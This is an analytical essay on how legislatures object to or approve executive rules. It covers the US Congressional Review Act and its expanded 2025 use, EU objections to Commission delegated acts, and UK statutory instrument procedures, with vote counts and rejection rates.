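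Even if the default causes much of the gap, officials may be acting rationally. A foreign ministry with a small legal department may never get to the question of the court, so the clause's default becomes the country's policy. Opting out also draws more attention than failing to opt in, because a government has to put its refusal in writing.

Comparing states within one treaty removes differences in subject matter. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants lets a state choose, when it joins, whether newly listed substances will bind it unless it objects or only if it accepts them. Australia, China and India chose to require their own acceptance. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, found that Australia had accepted none of 20 new substances, India eight and China 11. These figures are low, but states wary of new obligations are presumably the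 ones that choose this option, so the figures may partly reflect that wariness rather than the effect of requiring acceptance.

The IMO's history may be better evidence. Largely the same governments adopted similar technical amendments before and after 1974. The SOLAS amendments failed to take effect for years under explicit acceptance, then began to do so routinely under tacit acceptance. Other things changed too, but governments are unlikely to have suddenly become so much keener on safety rules. When few governments mind an amendment, the outcome probably depends mostly on how the rule treats silence. The IMO's experience is a weaker guide to measures like the Net-Zero Framework, where governments on both sides are paying close attention and would respond under either rule.

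van Aaken would apply the same reasoning to reservations, where silence also counts as acceptance. Objections are rare, especially to reservations to human rights treaties, and she suspects that many governments, particularly in small and poor countries, can't keep track of every reservation. The convention on racial discrimination treats a reservation as incompatible with the treaty only if two thirds of the parties object. She suggests that treaty drafters could let a much smaller share, such as 10%, strike one down, or could count silence as an objection. The second change would protect treaties from reservations that nobody has examined, but it would also strike down harmless ones whenever too few ministries found time to reply.

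## How often does the US Congress use its power to disapprove rules?

Congress very rarely disapproves rules. By early December 2026, it had used the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to strike down 43 federal agency rules. Agencies issued more than 107,000 rules over roughly the same period, so Congress struck down about 0.04% of them. But 22 of the 43 disapprovals came in 2025, and several of those overturned older decisions that agencies had not sent to Congress when they made them.

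Congress has given agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to write detailed rules that have the force of law. These rules take effect by default. Congress can disapprove a rule, but this is far harder than objecting at NATO, where one government can block a decision. Both the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the disapproval, and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes it, two thirds of each chamber must vote to override.

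Congress could always repeal a rule by passing an ordinary law, which needs the same approvals as a disapproval resolution. The Act adds a faster route through the Senate and bars the agency from reissuing the rule.

### From submission to disapproval

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, the package must include the rule's text, a short statement about the rule and its proposed effective date. The agency must say in the statement whether the rule is "major", which usually means it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, decides which rules are major.

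The Act then uses several counts of 60 days, which run at different speeds.

| What the 60 days are for | Which days count | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a major rule | Calendar days, from the later of publication and receipt by Congress | The rule can take effect, but Congress can still disapprove it |
| Introducing a disapproval | Days since Congress received the rule, leaving out recesses | Members can no longer introduce one under the Act |
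| Using the Senate's fast track | Days on which the Senate is in session | The disapproval has to follow the Senate's normal procedure |
| Carrying a rule over | Working days left in the session when the rule arrives | If there are fewer than 60, the count restarts on the 15th working day of the next session |

The 60-day period can last most of a year because recesses don't count. The Congress that opened on 3 January 2025 could disapprove rules from as early as 16 August 2024. One EPA rule on air pollution came out on 10 September 2024, and its disapproval became law on 20 June 2025, more than nine months later.

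The fast track matters because a minority of senators can block most bills by prolonging debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *A Lookback at the Law* (2024) explains how the Act avoids this. If a committee has not acted on a disapproval after 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition to bring it to the floor. Senators cannot then amend or postpone it, debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority decides. The House has no fast track, but its majority already controls the agenda.

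Once a disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force, and an agency already applying it must treat it as though it had never taken effect. Each disapproval covers one whole rule, so Congress can't delete one paragraph and keep the rest. The agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law authorises it. The Act also bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*).

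### Why the president's signature matters

Congress used to have a stronger power. When it gave lawmaking authority to the executive, it often kept what the Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026) calls a "legislative veto", which let it take back some of that authority. Many of these vetoes allowed a single chamber to cancel a decision without the president's approval.

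The Supreme Court ended vetoes by a single chamber of Congress in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. Under the law at the time, the suspension would stand unless either chamber objected before the end of its next session. A House committee reviewed 340 such cases and selected six, including Chadha's. The House then passed a resolution against all six suspensions without debate or a recorded vote. The Court held by seven votes to two that the House had been legislating. Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The House had acted without the Senate and had not presented its resolution to the president.

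To comply with *Chadha*, the Congressional Review Act sends each disapproval to the president. This makes it nearly useless against a sitting administration, because presidents rarely sign away their own administration's rules. Congress has struck down 43 rules, 42 of which were issued under a previous president of the other party. The exception is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's July 2017 rule on arbitration, issued when Donald Trump was president but Barack Obama's appointee still ran the bureau.

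The table gives the record up to December 2025, using the counts in Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025...* (2025).

| President | Disapprovals passed by Congress | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term | 22 | 22 | 0 |
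| Total | 59 | 42 | 17 |

Congress did not override any of the 17 vetoes. If it had not needed the president's signature, it would have struck down at least 59 rules instead of 42, and probably more, because members would have had more reason to try.

According to the American Action Forum, a research group that tracks disapprovals, successful ones usually come when the White House changes party and the new president's party also controls both chambers. This happened in 2001, 2017, 2021 and 2025. At other times, members often introduce disapprovals that have almost no chance of succeeding. A 2023 study by Balla, Dooling and Perez, cited by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, found that 71% of disapprovals came outside the carry-over period, which it attributes to members using them to take a public position.

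### Arms sales

Congress has a similar objection window for large foreign arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a proposed sale, and Congress then normally has 30 calendar days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. Before *Chadha*, the two chambers could stop a sale without the president. Since then, they have needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

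Up to the end of 2025, Congress had never stopped a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan removed the most controversial missiles, the shoulder-fired Stingers, from the package and vetoed the disapproval. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency, which let it sell about $8 billion of weapons to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without an objection window. Congress passed three disapprovals anyway, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

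Congress has been less successful at blocking arms sales than rules because the objection window for a sale is too short for the presidency to change hands. A new president can sign a disapproval of a predecessor's rule, but the president who would have to sign a disapproval of an arms sale is nearly always the one who proposed the sale. Congress still has some influence, as Reagan's concession on the Stingers shows. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees can also hold up a sale informally before the president sends the formal notice.

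### Measuring the objection rate

Congress had struck down 20 rules by the end of 2021, and it added 22 in 2025. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws from the 2025 session, so disapprovals made up almost a third of everything that Congress enacted. The 43rd, on mining in Minnesota, became law on 27 April 2026. The National Archives' *Public Laws*, which runs to 23 November 2026, has no others for that year under the Act. (It does list the disapproval of a tax law passed by the District of Columbia, but Congress reviews the District's laws under a separate statute.)

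Two more disapprovals passed the Senate on 3 December 2026, by 51 votes to 46 and 50 to 39. According to gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California’s Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions Rules* (2026), both had already passed the House and were waiting for Trump's signature as of 7 December. If he signs them, the total will be 45.

Trump has signed 39 of the 43 disapprovals, or 91%. Ballotpedia gives his share as 95% at the end of 2025, but its own figures are 38 of 42, which is 90%. Some pages still give a total of 37, which leaves out five disapprovals that Trump signed on 11 December 2025.

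The number of rules Congress could have struck down is less certain. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* says that agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 11* counts only 107,650 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, up to the end of 2025, so the two totals can't both be right. The institute also reports 92,249 rules in GAO's database by 20 January 2026. Dividing 43 by these totals gives a rate between 0.039% and 0.047%, so the choice of total makes little difference.

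These totals all include many rules that no member of Congress would bother to oppose, such as a Coast Guard order keeping boats away from a fireworks display. Scacchi (2025) found in *The Congressional Review Act* that members had introduced only 506 disapprovals by June 2025, against 91,730 rules. The totals also include rules that were never in danger of being overturned, because the president who would have had to sign the disapproval supported them.

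The rate is much higher for rules that a hostile president and Congress could overturn. GAO's database has 1,971 rules for 2024. If rules arrived at an even pace through the year and into January, about 850 came between 16 August 2024 and the end of Biden's term. Congress struck down 13 of these in the ordinary way, which is about 1.5%, or nearly 40 times the overall rate. Agencies tend to issue more rules before a change of president, so the real number was probably higher and the rate somewhat lower.

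Even this figure leaves out the rules that agencies finished early to protect them from disapproval. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) says the Biden administration completed its most important rules, including those on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, before the carry-over period began. OIRA then judged which later rules could go ahead without much risk of disapproval. Of the more than 100 major rules without a court-ordered deadline that came out during the period, Congress struck down only two. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the analysis, ran OIRA for most of this time, so he is partly assessing his own work. But the list contains few important rules, which supports his account, and he notes that prominent Republicans also remarked on this.

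OIRA could not protect every rule. Five of the 13 rules had court-ordered deadlines because groups that wanted the rules had sued to speed them up. Congress struck down all five, and the agencies may not issue similar rules, so the groups would probably have done better to wait.

The threat of disapproval can be enough to make an agency suspend a rule. In 1998 the Health Care Financing Administration suspended a rule on home health care agencies after members of Congress introduced a resolution to disapprove it. Congress never passed the resolution, so the case is not among the 43.

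### Reopening old decisions

Nine of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 did not follow the usual pattern. Three of them overturned permissions the EPA had given California to set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal government's. The EPA had granted one in 2023 and the other two shortly before Biden left office. It had not sent them to Congress, because it regarded them as decisions on one state's request rather than as rules. In February 2025, Trump's EPA sent all three to Congress so that lawmakers could overturn them.

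GAO had concluded in 2023 that such a permission was not a rule, and in March 2025 it said the same of all three. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, agreed, but the Republican majority went ahead anyway. On 21 May the Senate held a series of procedural votes that allowed the disapprovals to proceed, and it passed them the next day. Trump signed them in June.

The other six disapprovals concerned plans for managing federal land, mostly in Alaska and the western states. Republicans asked for GAO's opinion on these plans, and GAO found, as they had hoped, that the plans were rules. The Senate started its 60-day count from the date of each opinion instead of the date of the plan, so Congress could strike down a plan for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska that was more than three and a half years old. In an open letter, 31 legal scholars objected that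 treating these plans as rules went against long-standing interpretations of what such plans are.

One earlier example is from 2018, when Congress struck down a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans after a senator got GAO to declare the bulletin a rule.

Congress went further with the Minnesota decision, a Biden-era order from January 2023 that closed about 225,000 acres near the Boundary Waters wilderness to new mining for 20 years. The Trump administration submitted the order three years later, and Congress struck it down without waiting for an opinion from GAO. The sponsor, Representative Pete Stauber, said no opinion was necessary. The Biden administration "didn't send it to the House and Senate," he told Brugger (2026, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*).

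### Who starts the clock

This method works because the period for disapproving a rule starts when Congress receives it. If an agency never submitted a decision, a later administration can submit it at a convenient time. The method could apply to thousands of rules. The Federal Register has about 15,000 more rules than GAO's database, or 14% of its total. Some of the gap comes from delays in reporting, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute says that agencies also fail to report some rules. Guidance documents, which explain how an agency interprets the law, can also count as rules, and agencies rarely submit even the major ones in a form that is easy to track.

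Even when an agency submits a rule, the start of the review period can be uncertain. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that both chambers require paper copies, and the House also requires a signature in ink. Agriculture Department officials said that a rule can take weeks to get from the drop-off point at the Capitol to the right office. The House counts a rule as received when the parliamentarian's staff stamp it. For its own procedures, the Senate uses the day the Congressional Record prints a notice of receipt. Agencies can't know either date when they set a rule's effective date. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that this makes it "virtually impossible" to comply with the 60-day delay for major rules.

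Of the 462 major rules from Biden's term, 119 had effective dates that were too early, and their agencies had claimed no exception. For 43 of these, the delay was less than 30 days. Some rules reached Congress only after they were supposed to take effect.

Late delivery therefore gives Congress less time to act before businesses have to comply, but Congress keeps the power to disapprove the rule for longer. Neither effect seems good for a company deciding whether to buy new equipment. GAO recommends that Congress define when it has received a rule, for example as the moment of delivery to a named office. This would fix the problem for new rules, but it would not start the disapproval period for old decisions that agencies never delivered.

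### Is the wider use justified?

Supporters of the wider use say Congress is finally using a power it has neglected. Cramer (2026), a Republican senator's defence of that use, quotes the Act's sponsors' 1996 statement to the Senate on public concerns over new rules: "If these concerns are sufficiently serious, Congress can stop the rule." Scacchi, writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against regulation, complains that Congress has "barely touched" the Act and wants it to go further by passing the REINS Act, which would require Congress to approve major rules. His colleague Joe Luppino-Esposito told Brugger that agencies should send Congress a wider range of decisions, so that elected politicians are accountable for them.

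Their best point is that if an agency could keep the review window from opening by not submitting a decision, Congress would depend on the cooperation of the people it is supposed to oversee. This is fairly persuasive for the land plans, since GAO agreed that they were rules and that agencies should have submitted them. It is much weaker for the California permissions, where the EPA had followed long-standing practice and GAO had agreed with it.

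Critics worry about how far back Congress can now go. The Regulatory Review sees no obvious limit short of 1996, when the Act became law, and warns that the same reasoning casts doubt on every land plan that agencies never submitted. Oil and gas companies hold leases that depend on such plans, so this use of the Act could hurt some of the industries that have benefited from it. A company that relied on a decision for years could not have known that Congress might still review it.

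Another complaint is that the Senate's majority now decides what counts as a rule. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours regulation, told Brugger that a creative majority can "basically nullify the filibuster" this way. He exaggerates a little, because a disapproval can cancel a decision but not replace it. But the parliamentarian's advice doesn't bind the Senate and the Act restricts court review, so it is unclear who could stop a majority that stretched the definition. California has sued over the EPA's decision to submit its permissions as rules, but Brugger thinks the courts are unlikely to restore the permissions.

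Trump's EPA could have tried to withdraw California's permissions itself, but a later administration could then have granted them again. By getting Congress to disapprove them, it also restricted what later administrations may do, because of the ban on similar rules. The extent of that restriction depends on how courts read "substantially the same". The Regulatory Review reports that one federal appeals court has read the phrase narrowly, which would leave agencies more room to issue similar rules.

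Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, expected cases like California's to be "very, very rare". The two disapprovals that passed the Senate in December 2026 also concern permissions for California, this time to limit pollution from ships in port and from harbour craft such as tugboats. Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026) shows that only two Republicans voted against the disapproval on ships in port and no Democrat voted for it.

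A final cut-off would meet much of the criticism. Congress could, for instance, set a deadline for disapproving a decision of two years after its publication in the Federal Register, whether or not the agency has submitted it. Members would still have plenty of time to notice decisions that agencies had failed to send them, and companies would know when they could rely on a decision. But Republicans have little reason to give up a method that works for them, and a future Democratic president and Congress could use it against decisions made under Trump.

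## How often do the EU's legislators object to delegated acts?

The EU's legislators rarely object to delegated acts, which are rules that the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes under powers given to it by an EU law. The legislators are the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers represent the member governments. Either can block a delegated act on its own. *Overriding the European Commission’s rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) reports that the Commission sent them 545 delegated acts between December 2009 and April 2017. Parliament blocked six and the Council blocked two, about 1.5% in total.

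This is far above the US Congress's 0.04%, though the many trivial rules in the American total probably exaggerate the difference.

### How Article 290 works

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, in force since December 2009, allows a law to let the Commission supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". For example, a food law can define "nanomaterial" and let the Commission update the definition as the science changes. The law must state the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Parliament and the Council must make the essential choices themselves, though it can be hard to tell where a technical detail becomes a political choice.

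When the Commission adopts a delegated act, it sends the text to Parliament and the Council at the same time, and the act enters into force if neither objects before the objection window closes. Each law sets its own period, but Gallinella and Christiansen (2024), in *Delegated Rule-making in Times of Crisis*, give the usual one as two months with a possible extension, and Kaeding puts the normal maximum at four months. Without an extension, members of Parliament may not get to vote, because the full Parliament meets only at set times. Denys, in *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low-carbon hydrogen*, reports that the window for the hydrogen rules stayed open until November 2025 to leave time for a vote.

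The institutions may object for any reason, but neither can amend a delegated act, so each has to accept or reject the whole text. An older procedure, the "regulatory procedure with scrutiny" that the EU created in 2006, allowed objections on only three legal grounds.

The thresholds for objecting are high. In Parliament, a majority of all members, not just of those present, must vote for the objection. In the Council, an objection needs the support of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments representing a little over 35% of the population can therefore prevent a Council objection by not voting for it.

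If an act is urgent, the institutions can close the window early by giving notice that they won't object. Parliament can approve this notice by silence. According to the European Parliament's record for 22 April 2024, its president announced a committee's recommendation not to oppose an act. The recommendation would count as approved unless a political group or a small minimum number of members objected within 24 hours.

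Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power altogether. Neither had done so when Gallinella and Christiansen wrote. Revoking the power would stop every future act under the same law, including acts the legislators want, so it is a drastic response to one bad text.

### How absent members help the Commission

In November 2025 Parliament voted on a delegated act about labels for fruit and vegetables from Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed after Spain left in 1975. The Commission had written the rules after the EU's Court of Justice found fault with the EU's trade agreement with Morocco. In *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation*, Crespo Díaz and Dorfmann (2025) proposed an objection on behalf of Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

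Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not reject European Commission proposal on labelling* reports 359 votes for objecting and 188 against, with 76 abstentions. Almost two thirds of the members who voted for or against wanted to block the act, but the objection fell one vote short of the 360 it needed. Under an ordinary majority, it would have passed by 171 votes. Abstaining, as 76 members did, or not voting, as about 95 did, had the same effect as voting against the objection.

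The rule is easy to overlook. Agence Europe, a news service that specialises in the EU, first misreported the outcome. It explained in a correction, *By a single vote, European Parliament does not reject delegated act*, that a simple majority was not enough to reject the act.

When fewer members vote, objectors need a larger share of the votes. They need 58% if 623 members vote, as they did that day, and 72% if only 500 do. A member who doesn't want to defend an unpopular act in public can therefore help it survive by staying away.

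The table compares this vote with three others.

| Delegated act | For objecting | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and nuclear energy as green investments, July 2022 | 278 | 328 | 33 | 353 | Failed |
| Nanomaterials in food, April 2024 | 388 | 188 | 47 | 353 | Succeeded |
| Labels for Western Sahara produce, November 2025 | 359 | 188 | 76 | 360 | Failed |
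| Soybean biofuels, July 2026 | 388 | 248 | 24 | 360 | Succeeded |

The nanomaterials and Western Sahara objections were each voted on by 623 members, 188 of whom were opposed. The results differed because 29 more members voted for the nanomaterials objection instead of abstaining. Parliament had also grown from 705 seats to 720 between the votes, and the Western Sahara objection would have succeeded under the 2024 threshold of 353.

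### Gas and nuclear energy

The best-known failed objection would have failed even if it had needed only an ordinary majority. The EU keeps a list, called the taxonomy, of the economic activities that investors may describe as environmentally sustainable. In 2022 the Commission adopted a delegated act that added some gas and nuclear projects to the list, subject to conditions. It argued that these projects would help countries move away from coal. Opponents thought the act would mislead investors and draw money away from renewable energy.

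Two of Parliament's committees recommended an objection, by 76 votes to 62, but the full Parliament rejected it on 6 July by 328 votes to 278. The Council didn't object either, and the rules began to apply in January 2023. Austria challenged them in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in September 2025. Going to court is a poor substitute for objecting in time, because the challenger has to show that the Commission broke the law, not just that it made a bad choice.

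### Nanomaterials in food

The objection of April 2024 succeeded with 35 more votes than it needed. EU law requires food labels to use the word "nano" for engineered nanomaterials, which are extremely small manufactured particles. The Commission wanted to change the definition so that an ingredient would count only if at least half of its particles were smaller than 100 nanometres. It also wanted to exclude particles that are not solid, such as droplets in an emulsion.

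Parltrack's *Definition of 'engineered nanomaterials'* (2024) summarises Parliament's reasons. Members considered the 50% threshold arbitrary and less protective than how some countries, including France, read the existing definition. The European Food Safety Authority had recommended a lower threshold for food, such as 10%, because of uncertainty about safety. Many ingredients could have lost their "nano" label under the new definition.

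The vote blocked the Commission's definition, so the old one stayed in force. Parliament had also blocked a definition of engineered nanomaterials before the 2014 election, the earliest of the six successful objections on Kaeding's list. The vetoes kept both texts from taking effect, but in ten years they had not produced a new definition that both sides could accept.

### Soybean biofuels

In July 2026 Parliament blocked an act that it partly supported. The EU is phasing out support for biofuels made from crops whose expansion destroys forests and other land that stores a lot of carbon. The Commission's act would have set a phase-out timetable for palm oil and added soybeans to the list of high-risk crops, so that soy biodiesel would no longer count towards renewable energy targets by 2030.

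The European Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) accepts the timetable for palm oil and the act's corrections to a certification scheme in which a WTO panel had found faults in January 2025. The dispute was over soybeans. An existing rule classifies a crop as high-risk if more than 10% of its expansion since 2008 was onto carbon-rich land. The figure for soybeans was 8% in 2019. The Commission's new calculation started from 2014 instead of 2008, and Parliament thought soybeans would most likely still be under 10% if the Commission had kept the original year.

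Members could not delete the part on soybeans, so their objection also blocked the parts on palm oil and certification. They asked the Commission for a revised act that would keep those parts. A spokesperson for Parliament told OFI Magazine (2026) that the Commission would have to draft a new proposal.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026) shows how much attendance matters even to a large majority. An objection needs 360 votes, and the EPP and the three groups to its right hold 381 seats. But 33 of their members didn't vote, 14 voted against the objection and one abstained, leaving only 333 votes in favour. The objection succeeded because 55 other members supported it, about half of them from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats.

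### Counting the vetoes

The longest count, by Kaeding and Stack (2016) in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, covers both delegated acts and the older procedure. They found that between 2006 and 2016 Parliament vetoed 13 measures, which they put at under 0.8% of its files, and the Council vetoed 14, which they put at 0.2%.

The two percentages can't both be right if the institutions received roughly the same files, because 14 vetoes can't be a much smaller share of those files than 13. The European Parliament's *Activity Report on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* gives the number of measures Parliament received up to the end of 2016. If the Council received about as many, its rate was also about 0.7%.

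| | Older procedure | Delegated acts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures received by Parliament | 1,345 | 529 | 1,874 |
| Vetoed by Parliament | 8 (0.6%) | 5 (0.9%) | 13 (0.7%) |
| Vetoed by the Council | 12 (0.9%) | 2 (0.4%) | 14 (0.7%) |

Kaeding and Stack also collected failed attempts, but the figures of 13 and 14 include only vetoes that succeeded. Kaeding's later study of delegated acts gives the failures separately. Up to April 2017, Parliament considered 33 objections, equal to 6% of the 545 acts. Six succeeded, 11 failed in the full Parliament and 16 failed in committee.

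The 6% probably overstates the number of separate disputes. Ten of the 16 objections that failed in committee came from the agriculture committee and concerned subsidies and market support for farmers, including separate acts on olive oil, wine and fruit for schools. The successful objections covered more varied subjects: nanomaterials, cadmium in lighting, alcohol made from farm products, baby food, packaged investment products, and a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

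One of the Council's two vetoes was about Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Governments wanted more say over how they organised access to its secure service, and wanted the rules to bind the Commission and EU agencies as well as the member states. The other veto was about the format in which governments report research spending.

Vetoes seem to have stayed rare since then. Gallinella and Christiansen still described them as rare in 2024, although the Commission had adopted a record number of delegated acts in 2021. The Council did use its veto in March 2019, when the member governments unanimously rejected another list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories.

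The number of acts open to objection also depends on the Commission. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it had reviewed the delegated and implementing acts due that year and "deprioritised 30% of them". If it postponed the more contentious ones, the objection rate could fall even if legislators read the rest as closely as before.

### Why vetoes are rare

Kaeding and Stack offer two explanations, drawn from research on the veto that the US Congress had before 1983. The first is that a majority is hard to assemble. Delegated acts are often technical, and members have only a few months to understand a text, get an objection through a committee, secure time on the agenda and persuade hundreds of colleagues that the objection matters more than their other work.

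The other explanation is that the Commission wants to avoid open conflict with the institutions that delegate power to it. Voters don't elect the Commission, so a public defeat in an elected Parliament would be especially awkward for it. It also has to send Parliament new acts every month, and it has good reason to keep vetoes from becoming routine. It may therefore give way before a vote.

Both explanations predict few vetoes, so a count of vetoes can't distinguish between them. Kaeding could test a little further whether the difficulty of assembling a majority explains the low number. He expected the Council to object more often than Parliament, because a few dozen governments are easier to organise than more than 700 members from many parties. The Council vetoed more measures than Parliament under the older procedure but fewer delegated acts. The numbers are so small that one or two disputes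 could have produced either result.

The 2009 change of procedure made objecting easier, because legislators no longer had to show one of three legal grounds. Parliament's objection rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%, which is partial evidence that the legal grounds had not been the main obstacle.

Better evidence of how much the required majority matters comes from implementing acts, the Commission's rules for applying EU laws uniformly. Parliament can object to these by an ordinary majority, but its objections do not bind the Commission. It has passed more than 80 such objections since 2011, many on genetically modified crops and pesticides. In 2017 it objected to a new licence for the weedkiller glyphosate, and the Commission renewed the licence for five years anyway. Members seem quite willing to object when they need fewer votes. But they may also find it easier to support a non-binding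 objection, and the subjects are unusually controversial, so the lower threshold can't be the only reason.

Kaeding and Stack had no systematic way to test whether the Commission gives way early, because the bargaining is mostly off the record. Kaeding cites two cases under the older procedure in which committees drafted objections, one to rules on animal testing and one to rules on seatbelts for children in aircraft. The committees withdrew them before voting, after the Commission indicated that it would take their demands into account in a later revision. In its activity report, Parliament says that it has "often decided not to object" after receiving clarifications or a commitment from the Commission. This supports the explanation, though Parliament has an interest in presenting its scrutiny as effective. The report doesn't give the number of commitments the Commission made or kept.

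Gallinella and Christiansen are more sceptical. They see little sign of systematic control by the legislators and think the Commission appears to be in charge. The two accounts can easily both be true, because the Commission could accommodate the few committees that follow an act closely and face little constraint from the rest.

Kaeding and Stack also ask who gains from informal bargaining. Members have few staff, so they often rely on interest groups that have followed a subject for years and can offer a solution. The soybean vote shows how closely Parliament's position can match an interest group's. Three weeks before it, a coalition of farming, feed and biofuel organisations argued that demand for animal feed, rather than for oil, drives soybean production, and Parliament's resolution makes the same argument. The members may have reached this view independently, and the argument may be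 right, but an industry that persuades a committee can put pressure on the Commission with little effort.

### Consulting national experts first

Governments now raise many of their complaints before the objection window opens. Under the older procedure, national experts voted on a draft before the Commission could adopt it. Article 290 dropped this vote, and the Council became reluctant to let the Commission make delegated acts. In a 2016 agreement with Parliament and the Council, the Commission therefore promised to consult experts from every member state while drafting. The Commission must consult them but doesn't have to follow their advice.

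The European Commission, for example, consulted experts and the public on a recent change to the rules for auctioning greenhouse gas permits before Parliament and the Council had an act to which they could object. It discussed the change with its expert group on climate policy, sent the meeting papers to Parliament and the Council, and published a draft for four weeks from 8 December 2025. It received comments from 33 organisations and took them back to the experts on 22 January 2026.

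For a government, the expert group is usually a better place to complain than the Council, because the text is still easy to change and the government can get a hearing without the support of 19 others. The Commission also learns from the meetings how much opposition there is. It can keep a draft that three governments dislike and be fairly sure that the Council won't block it, but it has good reason to rewrite one that 20 dislike. Either way, the Council is unlikely to object to the final act.

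Parliament benefits less from this stage. Its experts may attend the meetings but seem to do so rarely, and those who go are staff rather than elected members. Some committees have made their own arrangements. According to Kaeding, the economic affairs committee publicly discusses one or two delegated acts, chosen by the political groups, about once a month. In financial regulation, EU agencies consult the public and write the first drafts, and the Commission has to go back to them if it wants substantial changes. These steps give members time to press for their own changes.

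*Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking* proposes to end the split between delegated and implementing acts. National representatives would deliberate with the Commission on both, and Parliament and the Council would each have a veto. Parliament's objections on subjects like glyphosate would then be binding. But if the veto kept the present threshold for delegated acts, a majority of all Parliament's members, some of the objections Parliament now passes on those subjects would probably fail.

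## Does requiring a yes vote stop more proposals?

In the UK Parliament, requiring a yes vote seems to stop very few proposals that silence would have let through. Parliament uses both procedures for ministers' rules and almost never rejects a rule under either. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and this requirement holds up many treaties, mostly because the Senate never votes on them. Much of the contrast comes from whether the proposer already has a majority and who decides when a vote takes place.

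### The two procedures at Westminster

British ministers make most of their detailed rules through statutory instruments, under an Act of Parliament that gives them the power and sets the procedure. Under the negative procedure, the instrument is law unless either house, the elected Commons or the unelected Lords, votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. The minister normally signs it first, so it can be in force while the objection window is open. Under the affirmative procedure, the minister usually presents a draft and can't sign it until the Commons and, in most cases, the Lords have approved it.

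According to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the research charity Hansard Society, about two thirds of the instruments presented to Parliament are negative ones that the minister has already signed, and 20 to 25% are drafts that need approval. With very few exceptions, neither house can amend an instrument.

An MP who wants to annul an instrument tables a motion known as a prayer. The Commons sets aside no fixed time for prayers, and the government controls most of its timetable, so ministers largely decide whether MPs can vote on one. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted 13 instruments that MPs prayed against in the 2019–21 session. The government scheduled debates on eight of them. Five of those debates took place after the 40-day objection period had ended, when it is unclear whether a vote to reject an instrument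 would bind the government. Even the Leader of the Opposition got debates on only seven of the 11 instruments he challenged.

Other MPs have much less success in getting a debate. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes the order that blocked Scotland's gender recognition bill. Fifty-two MPs from five parties signed a motion against it, but the objection window closed without a Commons debate on the order. Under the affirmative procedure, the government has to find time for a vote because it can't get its rule without one. The Lords usually finds time under both procedures.

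### How many refusals have there been?

In 2002 the government answered a peer's question about how many instruments Parliament had rejected since 1945. Hansard (2002), the official record of parliamentary proceedings, prints the list. The officials of the two houses who compiled it warned that it might be incomplete and that they had no records to calculate percentages from. The table sorts the entries by the kind of vote that stopped them and leaves out a defective document that the Speaker refused to put to a vote in 1954.

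| | Stopped by an objection | Refused approval |
|---|---|---|
| Commons, on the government's own motion | 2 | 4 |
| Commons, on other motions | 8 | 2 |
| Lords | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |

The four approvals that the Commons refused at the government's request were for new constituency boundaries in 1969. The law obliged the Labour government to present the boundary orders, but it didn't want the changes before the next election, so it asked its own MPs to vote them down. Half of the refusals in the right-hand column were therefore results the government wanted.

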